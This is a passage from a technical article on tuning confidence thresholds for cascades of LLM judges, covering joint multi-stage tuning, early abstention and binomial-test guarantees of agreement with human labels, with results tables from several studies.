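The first was 500 pairs from PPE, a collection in which each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model to the same prompt. The prompts cover expert knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following formatting instructions. The second was 270 JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the study had not used before. For each workload, 100 labelled pairs set the threshold and the rest were for testing. On the labelled pairs, the results were:

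| Threshold | PPE: kept | Change in accuracy | Lower bound | JudgeBench: kept | Change in accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 54 | −4.0 | −7.2 | 50 | −5.0 | −8.6 |
| 0.90 | 38 | −2.0 | −4.3 | 33 | −2.0 | −4.3 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| 0.99 | 13 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The lower-bound rule chose 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench. The point rule would have chosen 0.90 for both.

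The cascade then ran live on the other 570 pairs, calling GPT-6 only when Jev's confidence was below the threshold. For comparison, GPT-6 later judged the pairs that had not been escalated. Jev alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs. The cascade and GPT-6 alone were each right on 90.2%, and they also tied on each workload. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and cost $12.50 per 1,000 pairs, about a quarter less than the $16.60 for GPT-6 alone. It saved almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair against 1.91.

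The exact tie is partly luck. On PPE, the cascade gained two verdicts on expert knowledge and lost one each on mathematics and formatting. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from −0.7 to +0.7 points, well inside the tolerance. The JudgeBench result is weaker evidence, because at the threshold of 0.99 Jev decided only 18 of the 170 pairs.

The point rule would also have passed this test. At its threshold of 0.90, the cascade would have lost 0.25 points on PPE and 1.2 on JudgeBench, both within the two-point tolerance, and cost 62% of GPT-6's fee instead of 76%. The lower-bound rule's stricter thresholds saved three verdicts out of 570 for about $1.29, or 43 cents each, close to the price of a verdict in the sweep from 0.8 to 0.9. The operator turned out not to need the lower-bound rule here, but in the simulation an operator would have needed it nearly half the time.

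### Why a threshold does not transfer

Li and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that kept the cascade within half a point of GPT-6 on each benchmark. RewardBench needed no escalation. HaluEval needed a threshold of 0.8, which escalated 11% of items, and JudgeBench needed 0.99, which escalated 90%.

Part of the reason is that the same confidence corresponds to different error rates on different material. When Jev's confidence, averaged over both orders of the answers, was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Messoudi and Mansar measured the average gap between Jev's probabilities and the observed frequencies on six datasets, and found that it ranged from 3.4 points on a set of content moderation prompts to 29 points on a set of scientific documents. Burleigh points out that a threshold is more likely to transfer when confidence is well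 calibrated on both the old and new workloads, but an operator needs labels from the new workload to check this.

Even calibrated confidence would not be enough, because in the cost formula, whether to escalate also depends on the fallback's accuracy a₂. A verdict with a calibrated confidence of 0.85 is worth escalating on a logic puzzle that GPT-6 nearly always solves, but not on a matter of taste where GPT-6 is right 80% of the time.

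For the same reason, a new fallback needs a new threshold. With GPT-4.1 mini as the fallback, the point rule chose 0.5 on the same 96 labelled pairs. That threshold keeps all of Jev's verdicts, and the rule chose it because GPT-4.1 mini was no more accurate than Jev. The tolerance is relative to the fallback, so a weak fallback makes almost any threshold acceptable. An operator who switches to a much better fallback without changing the threshold may keep many verdicts that the new model would have corrected.

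The best threshold also depends on the first judge. Burleigh found that the best values for three small models marking the same student conversations were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.99. He checked them by choosing each threshold on four fifths of the 2,100 decisions and testing it on the remaining fifth, and the cascades' agreement with the experts barely changed. Overfitting is a minor problem with that many labels, but this check can't show whether the thresholds would suit a different set of conversations. The form of the question can also move a case across the threshold. When Li and colleagues asked Jev the same thing as a choice between two labels and as a yes-or-no question, its probabilities differed by 0.055 on average.

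A transferred threshold can be too strict as well as too loose. With CLM, the open model whose verdicts were close to guessing, Nandakishore found a threshold that met a 10% error target on only one of six benchmarks. That threshold kept at most six items on each of the other five.

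## Setting the thresholds of several stages together

A cascade with k stages has k − 1 thresholds, because the last stage decides every case that reaches it. A cascade of two judges and a human reviewer has two, one for the first judge and one for the fallback judge. Changing the first threshold also changes the effect of the second, because the first determines which cases reach the fallback judge, and those cases are harder than average. Setting the thresholds one after the other with the rules for a single threshold does not account for this interaction.

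### Raising the first threshold and recomputing the second stage

In the 1,000-case example, the first judge's threshold was 0.90 and the fallback's was 0.85. If the operator raises the first threshold to 0.95, 100 more cases go to the fallback. The first judge was right on 88 of them. The fallback decides 90 of them, 87 correctly, and sends the other 10 to the reviewers, who get 9 right.

| | First threshold 0.90 | First threshold 0.95 |
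|---|---|---|
| Kept by the first judge (right) | 700 (665) | 600 (577) |
| Passed to the fallback | 300 | 400 |
| Fallback's accuracy on all the cases it receives | 84.0% | 86.5% |
| Kept by the fallback (right) | 220 (198) | 310 (285) |
| Sent to reviewers (right) | 80 (72) | 90 (81) |
| Correct verdicts | 935 | 943 |
| Cost in units | 47,000 | 54,000 |

The fallback would be 93% accurate on all the cases, but inside the cascade its accuracy is 84% or 86.5%, depending on another judge's threshold. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, call this adverse selection, the insurers' term for what happens when the people who buy a policy are mainly those most likely to claim.

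The fallback's error rate at its threshold of 0.85 has also changed, from 10% of the cases it keeps to 8%, because it now receives easier cases too. If the operator chose 0.85 to hold that error rate at 10%, the threshold is now stricter than necessary.

The 100 extra calls to the fallback also cost 2,000 units, and the ten extra cases for reviewers cost 5,000. An operator who tuned the first threshold on the two judges alone would count six more correct verdicts for 2,000 units, or about 330 units each. With the reviewers included, the change yields eight more correct verdicts in total for 7,000 units, or 875 each.

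The operator can now recover the extra 7,000 units by lowering the fallback's threshold until 14 fewer cases go to reviewers. Suppose the fallback gets 11 of those 14 right and the reviewers would have got 13 right. The cascade then uses the same 47,000 units it started with and gives 941 correct verdicts, six more than at the start. Neither change would have looked attractive by itself to an operator with a fixed budget, because the first exceeds the budget and the second lowers accuracy.

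### One objective for all the thresholds

Zellinger and Thomson's formulation puts error and cost into one number. For thresholds t₁ to t₍ₖ₋₁₎, the operator minimises

share of wrong verdicts + λ × average cost per case

where λ says how much cost matters. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the amount the operator would pay to avoid one wrong verdict, so λ plays the part that the loss L played in the single-threshold formula. The table gives the value of the objective for five settings of the example cascade, with lower values better.

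| Cases to fallback, to reviewers | Wrong verdicts | Cost per case | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0004 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 0 | 8.3% | 7 | 0.153 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| 400, 0 | 7.7% | 9 | 0.167 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| 300, 80 | 6.5% | 47 | 0.535 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
| 400, 76 | 5.9% | 47 | 0.529 | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| 400, 90 | 5.7% | 54 | 0.597 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.062 |

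For an operator who would pay 100 units to avoid an error (λ = 0.01), the best setting uses the lower first threshold and no reviewers. The higher first threshold is better at 1,000 units, and reviewers become worthwhile at 2,500 units. At 10,000 units, the best setting sends 90 cases to reviewers. The original setting, with 300 and 80, is not the best at any value of λ.

Solving the problem for many values of λ traces the cost-accuracy frontier, and an operator who can't put a price on an error can pick a point on it. Zellinger and Thomson start with a tiny λ and raise it by 25% to 100% at a time until the cascade costs no more than its cheapest model. They fill the gap with averages where the best thresholds jump between two values of λ.

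*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) instead sets a budget and maximises accuracy within it. It also derives a condition for the best thresholds, based on the accuracy gained per unit of cost by passing on cases whose confidence lies exactly at a threshold. The cost includes every later stage those cases go through, and the ratio must be the same at every threshold. In the example, it was eight verdicts per 7,000 units at the first threshold and two per 7,000 at the fallback's, which is why moving money from the fallback to the first threshold helped.

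For two stages, the condition reduces to the single-threshold formula, q = a₂ − λ × c₂, except that a₂ is the fallback's accuracy on cases near the threshold instead of its average accuracy over all escalated cases.

A limit on average computation still allows a few cases to run through every stage. For cascades of image classifiers, Wang and colleagues also limited the combined computation of all the stages. One of their cascades then needed at most 9.8 billion operations per image instead of 14.2 billion, while the average rose only from 3.4 to 3.6 billion. An operator of a judge cascade could limit the time any one case takes in the same way.

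### Trying every combination

The simplest way to set the thresholds together is to try every combination. With 50 candidate values per threshold, three stages have 50² = 2,500 combinations, and five stages have 50⁴ = 6.25 million. Replaying stored verdicts makes each combination quick to test, as it did for the image classifiers, so the search is trivial for three stages and feasible for five. Bouchard searched cascades of up to five models exhaustively, with a program that skips thresholds no case would reach and branches that can't beat the best result so far.

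He also tested a shortcut based on the equal-ratio condition. The program estimates the ratio at each threshold from labelled cases with scores near it, then shifts escalations from the threshold with the lower ratio to the one with the higher. It keeps a move only if it improves accuracy or lowers the cost. On average, its results were within 0.07 percentage points of those from the exhaustive search on the labelled cases and within 0.12 points on new ones.

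Having too few labels is a harder problem to solve. In a calibration set of 300 cases, only 30 or 40 may reach the third stage, and the setting that scores best among millions on so few cases does so partly by luck.

### Modelling how the judges' confidences move together

Because labels are scarce, Zellinger and Thomson fit a small statistical model to the judges' confidences and optimise the thresholds on that statistical model instead of the raw cases. Their procedure has six steps.

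The operator first calibrates each model separately. On multiple-choice questions, the raw signal is the highest probability the model gives to any option. For open answers, the model is asked in a follow-up prompt whether its answer is true, and the raw signal is the probability it gives to "Y". These values cluster near 1, so the method spreads them out by replacing p with ln(1/(1 − p)). A raw 0.98 becomes 3.9, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, then converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct. The spreading step reduced the average calibration error by 28.2%.

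Next, the operator fits a distribution to each model's confidence scores. It combines two beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, with separate probability masses at the lowest and highest scores. These masses are needed because some models report complete certainty very often. GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

The third step links neighbouring models. A copula is a formula for how two quantities go together once each has been replaced by its rank. If a case has rank 0.3 for a judge, the judge is less confident on 30% of cases and more confident on the rest. The Gumbel copula gives the share of cases that rank below u for one judge and below v for the next:

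C(u, v) = exp(−[(ln 1/u)^θ + (ln 1/v)^θ]^(1/θ))

It has one parameter, θ, which comes from Kendall's τ as θ = 1/(1 − τ). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of cases that the two judges order the same way by confidence, minus the share they order in opposite ways. If they order three pairs in four the same way, τ is 0.5 and θ is 2.

Suppose each judge's threshold is set so that 30% of all cases fall below it. If the two judges' confidences were unrelated, 9% of cases would fall below both thresholds. With θ = 2, the formula gives 18%. This means 61% of the cases the first judge passes on will also fall below the second judge's threshold, about twice the 30% an operator would expect from the second judge's record on all cases. The rate is higher because the first judge passes on harder cases, and a few dozen labelled examples are enough to estimate the size of this effect.

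The fourth step chains the pairs with a Markov assumption. The third judge's confidence may depend on the second's, but once the second's is known, the first's gives no further information about it. The share of cases that fall below all three thresholds is then 0.3 × 0.61 × 0.61, or about 11%, against 2.7% if the judges' confidences were independent. Under this assumption, only k − 1 numbers are needed to describe how the confidences of k models in a cascade are related.

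The fifth step computes accuracy and cost. Since the confidences are calibrated, the expected share of right verdicts at a stage is the average confidence of the cases it keeps. The expected cost is the sum, over all stages, of the share of cases that stop at a stage times the combined price of the stages up to and including it. Both formulas change smoothly with the thresholds, so in the last step a standard optimiser can use their gradients to find the best setting. The time this takes grows slowly with the number of stages, whereas the time for a grid search grows exponentially.

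The assumptions hold only roughly. Among Meta's Llama models, those closest in size had the most similar confidences. For the 405-billion-parameter model on MMLU, τ rose from 0.21 with the smallest model to 0.57 with the 70-billion one. The pattern was weaker across companies, which matters because judge cascades usually mix them. The same large model agreed better with Llama 70B (0.58) than with a Qwen model of nearly the same size (0.46). The accuracy formula also assumes that a confidence of 0.9 means 90% right even among cases that an earlier model escalated. Calibration on all cases doesn't guarantee that, and it is doubtful because judges share errors.

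To test the method, Zellinger and Thomson built all 26 possible cascades from five Llama models and tuned them on about 300 examples from each of six benchmarks. They measured the area under the curve of error against cost, where a 1% reduction means roughly 1% fewer errors at the same cost. They compared the method with a grid search using 40 values per threshold and with Bayesian optimisation, a general-purpose method that uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try.

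| Reduction in area, three or more models | Against Bayesian optimisation | Against grid search |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 labelled examples | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 30 or fewer | 10.2% | 5.6% |

These percentages are relative. If a cascade tuned by Bayesian optimisation was wrong on 20% of cases, the new method would reduce that to about 19.1%. If the cascade was tuned by grid search, the new method would reduce 20% to 19.6%. The advantage grew with the length of the cascade and was largest where labels were scarcest, as expected if the method's built-in assumptions compensate for missing data. With two models, the new method did about as well as the other methods, and Zellinger and Thomson recommend grid search in that case.

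### Letting a cheap model give up early

When a cascade can abstain or send a case to a human reviewer only after its last model, each such case incurs the cost of every model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) adds a second, lower confidence threshold to each stage. The model answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold and passes the case on if its confidence is between the two. If its confidence is below the lower threshold, the case leaves the cascade undecided, without a call to any later model.

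The objective gains a third term:

share of wrong answers + λ₁ × average cost + λ₂ × share of cases abstained on

where only answers the cascade actually gives can be wrong. The last model needs a lower threshold as well, so there are 2k − 1 thresholds in all, and three models need five. Fifty values for each would make 312.5 million combinations, so Zellinger and colleagues adapted the copula method instead.

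Early exits reduce costs if a small model can predict when the large one would abstain. In one of the paper's illustrations, the large model abstains on 30% of cases, and the small model predicts a fifth of those abstentions with a precision of 80%. It therefore exits early correctly on 6% of all cases and wrongly on 1.5%. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the total cost falls by about 7%, and abstentions rise from 30% to 31.5%.

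They compared 16 two-model cascades on six benchmarks, with early abstention and with abstention only at the end. On average, early abstention cut cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1 percentage points. Errors fell only from 13.7% to 13.0% of cases, or about one error avoided for every six extra abstentions, and abstaining on more cases would lower the error rate even if the model chose them badly. The cost saving is the stronger result. It was largest when the two models' prices differed most, and exceeded 21% when the 405-billion-parameter Llama model followed one with 1 or 3 billion.

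The combined loss, averaged over many values of the two λs, fell by only 2.2%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it rose by 2.0%, and the cascade from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o did 16.9% worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a cascade of two Qwen models did 11.8% worse. The gains came mostly when the operator cared about cost and didn't much mind abstentions.

That condition often fails when the undecided cases go to people. In the 1,000-case example, skipping the fallback for all 80 cases that end with reviewers would save 1,600 units out of 47,000. But if a case that the fallback would have settled for 20 units goes straight to a reviewer, it costs 500. Leaving aside any accuracy that the reviewers add, early exits would break even only if 96% of them would have reached reviewers anyway, far more than the 80% in the illustration. Early abstention makes more sense if an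 operator can drop the undecided cases, for instance when filtering training data.

### How much a third model adds

Joint tuning matters less if a cascade doesn't need many stages. Bouchard let a program choose both the models and their thresholds, from a pool of eight models, for 500 budgets on each of five benchmarks. He tried nine ways of scoring confidence. Cascades of up to two models beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve average accuracy on new questions in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

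Overfitting explains part of this. The program often picked three models when it was allowed to, because they did better on the labelled questions, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

The rest of the explanation lies in what confidence measures. Bouchard proves that the gain over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is the difference between two terms of the form

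π × (1 − π) × (AUROC − ½)

In the first term, π is the current model's accuracy, and the AUROC measures how well the model's confidence predicts whether its own answer is correct. The second term uses the accuracy of the rest of the cascade's answer, and the AUROC of the same confidence for predicting whether that answer is correct. With accuracies of 85% and 93% and AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.70, the gain is 4.5 − 1.3 = 3.2 points. If both AUROCs were 0.85, the gain would shrink to 2.2 points. A first model that is unsure only because a question is hard for every stage will pass on many questions that no stage gets right.

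Bouchard checked this with simulated confidence scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only each model's own errors, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when he kept the AUROC at 0.9 but mixed in difficulty that all the models shared. The real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80.

His pool contained only language models, so the result doesn't rule out a human as the third stage. A person costs far more than any model but may well be right on cases that every model gets wrong, as the reviewers in the 1,000-case example often are.

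### Tests with judges

All three studies tested models on answering questions, and some also tested them on writing summaries or code. Judging differs in ways that could matter. For example, a judge has only two possible verdicts, so if one is wrong, the other is right.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on judging. Three decision models checked texts in sequence for five kinds of error. The most accurate model went first and weaker ones gave second opinions, the reverse of the usual order. All the models were cheap, so the aim was accuracy rather than savings.

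Liu and colleagues set each threshold as the share of cases to pass to the next stage, because the same confidence score means different things for different models. GPT-6 Luna had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 65% of its decisions, and Cloudflare's clef on 25%. They tried 36 combinations of shares for the first two models, with each share ranging from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. The table shows the best combination for each kind of error. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on texts with the error and accuracy on texts without it. GPT-6 Sol is a generative judge that costs far more.

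| Kind of error | Passed on by first model | Passed on by second | Cascade | Its first model alone | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 30% | 10% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Makes up facts | 20% | 50% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Departs from the source text | 20% | 0% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 0% | none | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks instructions | 10% | 10% | 71.8% | 71.1% | 78.9% |

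On the first three kinds of error, the cascade beat its best member by 1.9 to 3.3 points for 1.2% to 3.3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. The best combination differed for each kind of error. For texts that depart from their source, the third model did not help, and for made-up facts the second model passed on half of the cases it received. For self-contradiction, passing on any cases made the verdicts worse. The models' errors overlapped most on that kind, so a second opinion from a weaker judge could correct few of them.

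Choosing the best of 36 settings on the same texts used to measure its accuracy overstates that accuracy, so Liu and colleagues also chose the shares on four fifths of the texts and tested them on the remaining fifth. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.52 points. The gains over the first model remained on the same three kinds of error, but the lead over GPT-6 Sol became small enough to be due to chance. There was little room for overfitting, because each kind of error had at least 1,600 texts and there were only 36 settings to choose from. The order of the models was still chosen on the full set of texts, so the estimate remains slightly too high.

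The penalty can be larger even with one threshold. In one comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, a two-judge cascade was 1.4 points less accurate than the best single judge when they chose its threshold with hindsight, and 3.0 points less accurate when they chose it on separate cases.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each judge so that the verdicts that judge doesn't escalate agree with people's at a target rate. The target was 81% on a set of summaries. In every cascade of three judges, the strongest model received fewer than 30% of the cases. Raising the target sent more cases to the stronger judges.

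## Guaranteeing agreement with people across all stages

The threshold rules described so far measure a cascade against its own fallback judge or a penalty for each error. Jung and colleagues instead aim to guarantee agreement with people. The operator picks a tolerance α and a risk δ, and the method finds thresholds such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the kept verdicts agree with the human majority at a rate of at least 1 − α. Setting both to 0.1 guarantees at least 90% agreement with at least 90% probability.

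The probability comes from the random choice of calibration sample. If 100 teams each labelled their own sample and followed the method, about 90 or more would end up with thresholds that meet the target. The rest would miss it and couldn't tell from their data. The guarantee doesn't apply to cases that the models leave undecided.

### The test for one judge

The method tests a list of thresholds fixed in advance, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, it counts the calibration cases the judge would keep and how many of the judge's verdicts on them differ from the human label. From these counts it computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate at which the probability of seeing that few disagreements or fewer is at least δ. If the bound is at most α, the method moves on to the next threshold. Otherwise it stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

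Suppose a threshold keeps 100 cases and α is 0.1. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, the binomial distribution gives a 5.8% chance of seeing five disagreements or fewer, and an 11.7% chance of six or fewer. With δ = 0.1, the threshold therefore passes with at most five disagreements, whereas the point rule would accept up to ten. Even with no disagreements, a threshold must keep at least 22 cases to pass.

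### Why the promise survives three judges

In a cascade, the method runs this test once per judge. It sets the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration set and removes the cases that this judge would keep. It then sets the second judge's threshold on the remaining cases, and so on to the last judge. Each later judge's test therefore uses the harder mix of cases that it will receive in use.

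Each test also runs at a risk level of δ divided by the number of judges. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each test has at most a 3.3% chance of wrongly approving a threshold. This stricter level allows four disagreements in 100 kept cases instead of five, and raises the smallest sample that can pass with no disagreements from 22 cases to 33.

The cascade's disagreement rate is the average of the judges' rates, weighted by how many of the decided cases each judge keeps. If three judges keep 28%, 28% and 44% of the decided cases and disagree with people on 8%, 9% and 10% of the cases they keep, the overall rate is 9.2%. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest value, so the cascade can exceed 10% only if at least one judge does. Each judge exceeds 10% with a probability of at most 3.3%, so the chance that any of the three does is at most 3 × 3.3% = 10%. This limit holds even if the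 judges tend to exceed 10% together, because overlap can only lower the chance that at least one does.

Longer cascades need more labels. With ten judges, each test would run at 1%, and a clean sample would need 44 cases.

### Using the same labels twice

The proof treats the earlier judges' thresholds as fixed when it reaches a later judge, but the procedure sets all the thresholds using the same labelled cases. The scan for the first judge's threshold stops where disagreements start to accumulate, so the calibration cases just below that point are not a random sample of the cases that the judge will later pass on. They probably include too many that it gets wrong. Since judges share errors, this would make the second judge's test slightly too strict. That would be harmless, but the proof doesn't show that the test errs in this direction.

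*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of reuse for multi-stage decisions in general. In one of its examples, two stages should each pass half of the cases that reach them, so 25% should pass both. When the same 40 calibration cases are used for both stages, 24.4% do. The discrepancy can be positive or negative and is inversely proportional to the number of calibration cases, so it should be small with 500 labels. It can become serious if the operator refits a confidence score between stages on cases already used. The results are for a different test from the binomial one, so they only suggest how large the problem is in a judge cascade.

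Their remedy is a fresh labelled sample for each stage, which requires many labels. Splitting 500 labels among three judges leaves about 167 for each. In the TL;DR experiment described below, the first judge decided about 16% of all cases, which would be 26 of its 167. It needs at least 33 even with no disagreements, so a strict version of that experiment would have required a larger calibration set.

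### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, models from 2023 and 2024 that are much weaker than current judges. They tested it on TL;DR, a collection of posts with pairs of summaries, where several people had compared each pair. They also used Chatbot Arena, where each pair of chatbot answers had only one vote, so the "human majority" is one person's choice.

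Each of 1,000 random splits used 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds and the rest to test them. The target was 90% agreement on TL;DR and 85% on Chatbot Arena, with δ = 0.1. The table gives the share of cases each method decided and the share of runs that met the target.

| Method | TL;DR: coverage | Runs on target | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Runs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
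| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Cascade, thresholds equal to the target | 64.6% | 0% | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4, point rule | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the binomial test | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade with the binomial test was the only method to meet the target in about 90% of runs. GPT-4 with the point rule covered nearly as many cases but missed the target in about half of its runs, much as the point rule did in the simulations with Jev.

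GPT-4 decided 43.5% of the kept cases on TL;DR and 17.5% on Chatbot Arena. As the last judge, it also ran on every undecided case, so it must have run on about 69% of all cases on TL;DR and about 48% on Chatbot Arena.

Measuring confidence adds to the cost because Jung and colleagues prompt each judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot instructions, this method, called Simulated Annotators, raised the AUROC of GPT-4's confidence from 0.64 to 0.72. With random labels on the examples, the AUROC was still 0.71, so most of the gain seems to come from asking repeatedly with varied prompts.

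On Chatbot Arena, the cascade with five prompts per judge cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4, still met the target in 90.3% of runs, and covered 60.9% of cases instead of 63.2%. An operator would rarely want to pay over four times as much for 2.3 more percentage points of coverage.

The thresholds in the experiment look looser than the written procedure would make them. Mistral-7B decided about 15% of the Chatbot Arena cases, or about 75 of the 500 calibration labels. At the 3.3% level, the test accepts at most five disagreements among 75 kept cases, so the judge has to agree with people on 93% of them to certify 85% agreement. The cascade should therefore exceed its target by several points in a typical run, but its average agreement was 85.8%. An operator who follows the written procedure should expect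 lower coverage than the table shows.

### The same method with newer judges

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, an 85% target and the same δ of 0.1. A cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B met the target in about 90% of runs on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but in only 74% on TL;DR and 47% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A second cascade, which started with Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, met the target in 37% to 74% of runs across the four datasets.

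Jin and colleagues blame the confidence scores, arguing that the method assumes disagreement falls as confidence rises and that this is often false. They trained a small network to produce confidence scores that were better ordered, using the judge's probabilities under many different prompts. This raised the success rate in every setting, but only to 52% and 43% on HH-RLHF.

Their explanation must be incomplete, because the test is valid even when confidence is poorly ordered. Take the first threshold on the list whose true disagreement rate is above α. The procedure can select that threshold or a lower one only if that threshold passes the test, which the binomial bound allows with probability at most δ. Otherwise, the procedure has already stopped at a threshold that meets the target. Poorly ordered confidence should therefore make the scan stop early and reduce coverage, but the guarantee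 should still hold.

The ordering would matter if a program skipped failing thresholds and took the lowest one that passes anywhere on the list. Chance also affects the measured rates, since a cascade whose true agreement is just above 85% will sometimes score below 85% on a finite test set. That could explain a success rate somewhat under 90%, but it is very unlikely to explain one of 37%.

### Choosing among ten answers

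*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* extends the method from choosing the better of two answers to choosing the best of several, which is often what operators want. With ten candidates, a judge spreads its probability over many options, some of them nearly as good as the best, so its highest probability is a poor sign of whether it picked the right one.

The paper measures the disorder by counting the pairs of thresholds in which the stricter one gives lower agreement. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates, 24% with ten and 34% with twenty.

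The remedy is to have the judge rank all ten answers and keep the top k as a shortlist. The method chooses the smallest k that would have included the human favourite in slightly over 90% of the calibration cases. For a new case, the shortlist then has at least a 90% chance of containing the favourite.

In the second step, the judge picks one answer from the shortlist. Its confidence is now the gap between its top two scores. The binomial test sets a threshold on that gap so that at most 10% of the kept picks are wrong when the favourite is on the shortlist. Multiplying the two steps' 90% targets gives an overall target of 81%.

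The multiplication also requires that the shortlist miss the favourite no more often in kept cases than in general. The paper's measurements support this assumption. For Qwen2.5 72B, the shortlist missed the favourite in 8.4% of all TL;DR cases but in 0.5% of those with a gap of at least 0.8.

The table compares cascades on TL;DR with ten candidates and the 81% target, over 1,000 splits.

| Cascade | Without shortlist: coverage | Runs on target | With shortlist: coverage | Runs on target |
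|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 32B, 72B | 60% | 65.7% | 78% | 93.1% |
| Llama 8B, Llama 70B, GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 68.3% | 81% | 94.2% |
| Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 67B, GPT-OSS 120B | 58% | 64.8% | 77% | 91.6% |
| Llama 8B, Qwen 32B, Qwen 72B | 61% | 66.9% | 79% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek 16B, Qwen 72B | 57% | 63.5% | 74% | 91.4% |

The shortlist improved both columns, and results on three other datasets were similar. The cascades also decided more cases than their strongest member alone, because each judge is confident about some cases on which the others are not. GPT-OSS 120B with a shortlist covered 70% of cases on its own, while the cascade that ends with it covered 81%.

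The strongest of three models decided fewer than 30% of the covered cases, but it ran on about 42% to 43% of all cases, including the undecided ones.

The gap between the two methods may be smaller or larger than the table suggests, because some of the paper's figures contradict each other. For GPT-OSS 120B alone without a shortlist, average agreement on TL;DR was 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, yet 24% of runs fell below 81%. Even allowing for rounding, a distribution with that average and spread can have at most about 16% of runs below 81%. The argument about well-ordered confidence also applies here, so poorly ordered confidence alone should not have made cascades without a shortlist miss the promised agreement.

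The human labels are also less direct than in the pairwise tests. The datasets contain comparisons of two answers, so the researchers treated the answer people preferred most often as the favourite. Where a question had too few answers, they added answers written by other models, which no person had compared with the favourite.

### Which cases the promise covers

All of these guarantees require calibration cases that resemble the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this requirement by splitting Chatbot Arena so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test cases. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91.0% of runs, though its coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. Moving from everyday chat to mathematics is a harder change for a judge than seeing new chatbots answer the same kind of question, and the differences between RewardBench and JudgeBench suggest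 that thresholds calibrated on chat would not work for mathematics.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over kept cases, so a cascade can meet its target overall and still fall well short on one kind of case, as Jev's cascade with GPT-5.6 did on JudgeBench.

Some methods guarantee even less. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the tolerance α, rather than the risk δ, among the stages and checks each stage on its own labelled cases. It counts errors as a share of all cases. If a stage keeps 10 cases out of 100 and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20% by Jung and colleagues' measure, but it uses only two percentage points of α. The stages' contributions add up, and the check shows which stage has exceeded its share.

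However, a cascade can satisfy such a limit by deciding very few cases, no matter how unreliable its verdicts are. The limit also holds only on average over calibration samples, so an operator with an unlucky sample may exceed it by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues report their main results at a limit of 45%. On MMLU, the cheapest of their three models was wrong on only 25% of the questions when it answered them all, so the MMLU test provides little evidence of how the method performs under tight limits.

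An operator who needs 90% agreement on mathematics has to calibrate on mathematics cases. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each judge must keep at least 33 labelled mathematics cases if it agrees with the human labels on all of them, and more if it doesn't. If the guarantee has to hold for five kinds of case at once, the operator must divide δ among 15 tests, which raises the minimum to 48 cases for each judge and kind.

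## Human reviewers as the last stage

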